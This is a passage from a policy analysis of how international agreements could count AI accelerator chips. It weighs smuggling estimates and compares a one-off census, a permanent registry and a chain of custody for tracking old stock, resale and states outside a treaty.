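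The difference is not proof, because customs offices commonly record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear as a Malaysian import in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. The figures also cover all servers, including those with no accelerators. At $45,000 an accelerator, the difference would buy about 70,000 of them, enough to justify asking for the underlying declarations.

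Epoch AI also estimated smuggling in two ways. It scaled up the publicly alleged diversions to get a central estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents, and it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell to get 700,000. The two results are close, but their ranges, 180,000 to 1.6 million and 230,000 to 2.3 million, are so wide that they would probably have overlapped even if one estimate was badly wrong.

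The other way to narrow these figures is to collect more individual records. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" diversion, because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in them.

### A census, a registry and a chain of custody

People who want a permanent count of accelerators have proposed three main methods. Aarne and Petrie's census would locate existing chips at one point in time. A registry would be permanent, and owners would report every purchase, sale and move, much as car owners do. Under a chain of custody, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Proposals often combine these methods. Of the eight sets of ideas for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included a registry of chip locations and six included production tracking.

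| Problem | One-off census | Permanent registry | Chain of custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old stock | Good where makers still have their files | Only what owners report | Not covered |
| Resale | Misses every later sale | Good if both sides report | Good until somebody breaks the chain |
| Chips designed and sold in one country | Relies on that country's companies | Relies on that country's government | Good if inspectors can enter the factories |
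| States outside the treaty | Shows what makers sold there | Not covered | Can stop new deliveries |

The main argument for a census is that it could cover chips already sold. A chain of custody can't follow a chip that left the factory in 2021, and a registry would depend on owners reporting their chips. But the makers' records are less complete for older chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* has estimates starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers it covers, because less information is available for earlier years. US exporters are also allowed to destroy many of their records after five years.

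Rapid growth in sales limits this problem. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, chips more than five years old would make up only about 1% of all the computing power ever sold. But 1% of 20.2 million H100 equivalents is still about 200,000, and old chips attract little attention when they change hands.

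A census is weakest on resale because it starts to go out of date the day after it finishes. A registry handles resale much better if the buyer and seller both have to report, since one party's report would reveal that the other's was missing. It fails if neither reports, or if the buyer is a front company that files correct paperwork. If anyone could hold up to 16 H100 equivalents without registering them, a buyer could collect 1,000 from 63 sellers. The registry would therefore need to cover small lots, even if inspectors never visited their owners.

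With a chain of custody, a chip can't legitimately leave the monitored system. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that theft in transit becomes more worthwhile as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but they don't think the method fails at any particular number. That seems plausible while the chips come from a handful of factories. A chain of custody requires far more of companies than the other two proposals, because a data centre wanting to sell 500 used accelerators would need the inspectors' agreement.

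Most AI chips that never leave their designer's country are American, though they are often discussed as a Chinese problem. The United States has 72% of the computing power added since 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With a census or a registry, foreign inspectors would have to rely on the companies and government of the country they were checking. A chain of custody avoids this, but only if each side lets the other's inspectors into its chip factories and packaging plants, which neither government is likely to welcome.

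None of the three works well for a state outside the treaty. Members could add up what their companies had delivered there, which gives a ceiling for lawful new deliveries, but they would know little about what the state had scrapped, resold or bought second-hand. Koopmanschap and Barten propose presuming that any transfer to such a state is forbidden. This would stop the stock from growing through lawful trade but do nothing about the chips already there. If such a state were a busy trading hub, every member's balance would also become less certain, since any missing chip might have passed through there.

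The proposals work best in sequence. The census has to come first, because a registry that starts without one will contain only what owners choose to disclose, and some of the files the census needs are already old enough to be destroyed. The registry can then keep the census up to date while governments negotiate over access to factories. At the rate Broadcom shipped Google's accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, those chips alone add nearly 700,000 H100 equivalents to the existing stock during each month of negotiation.
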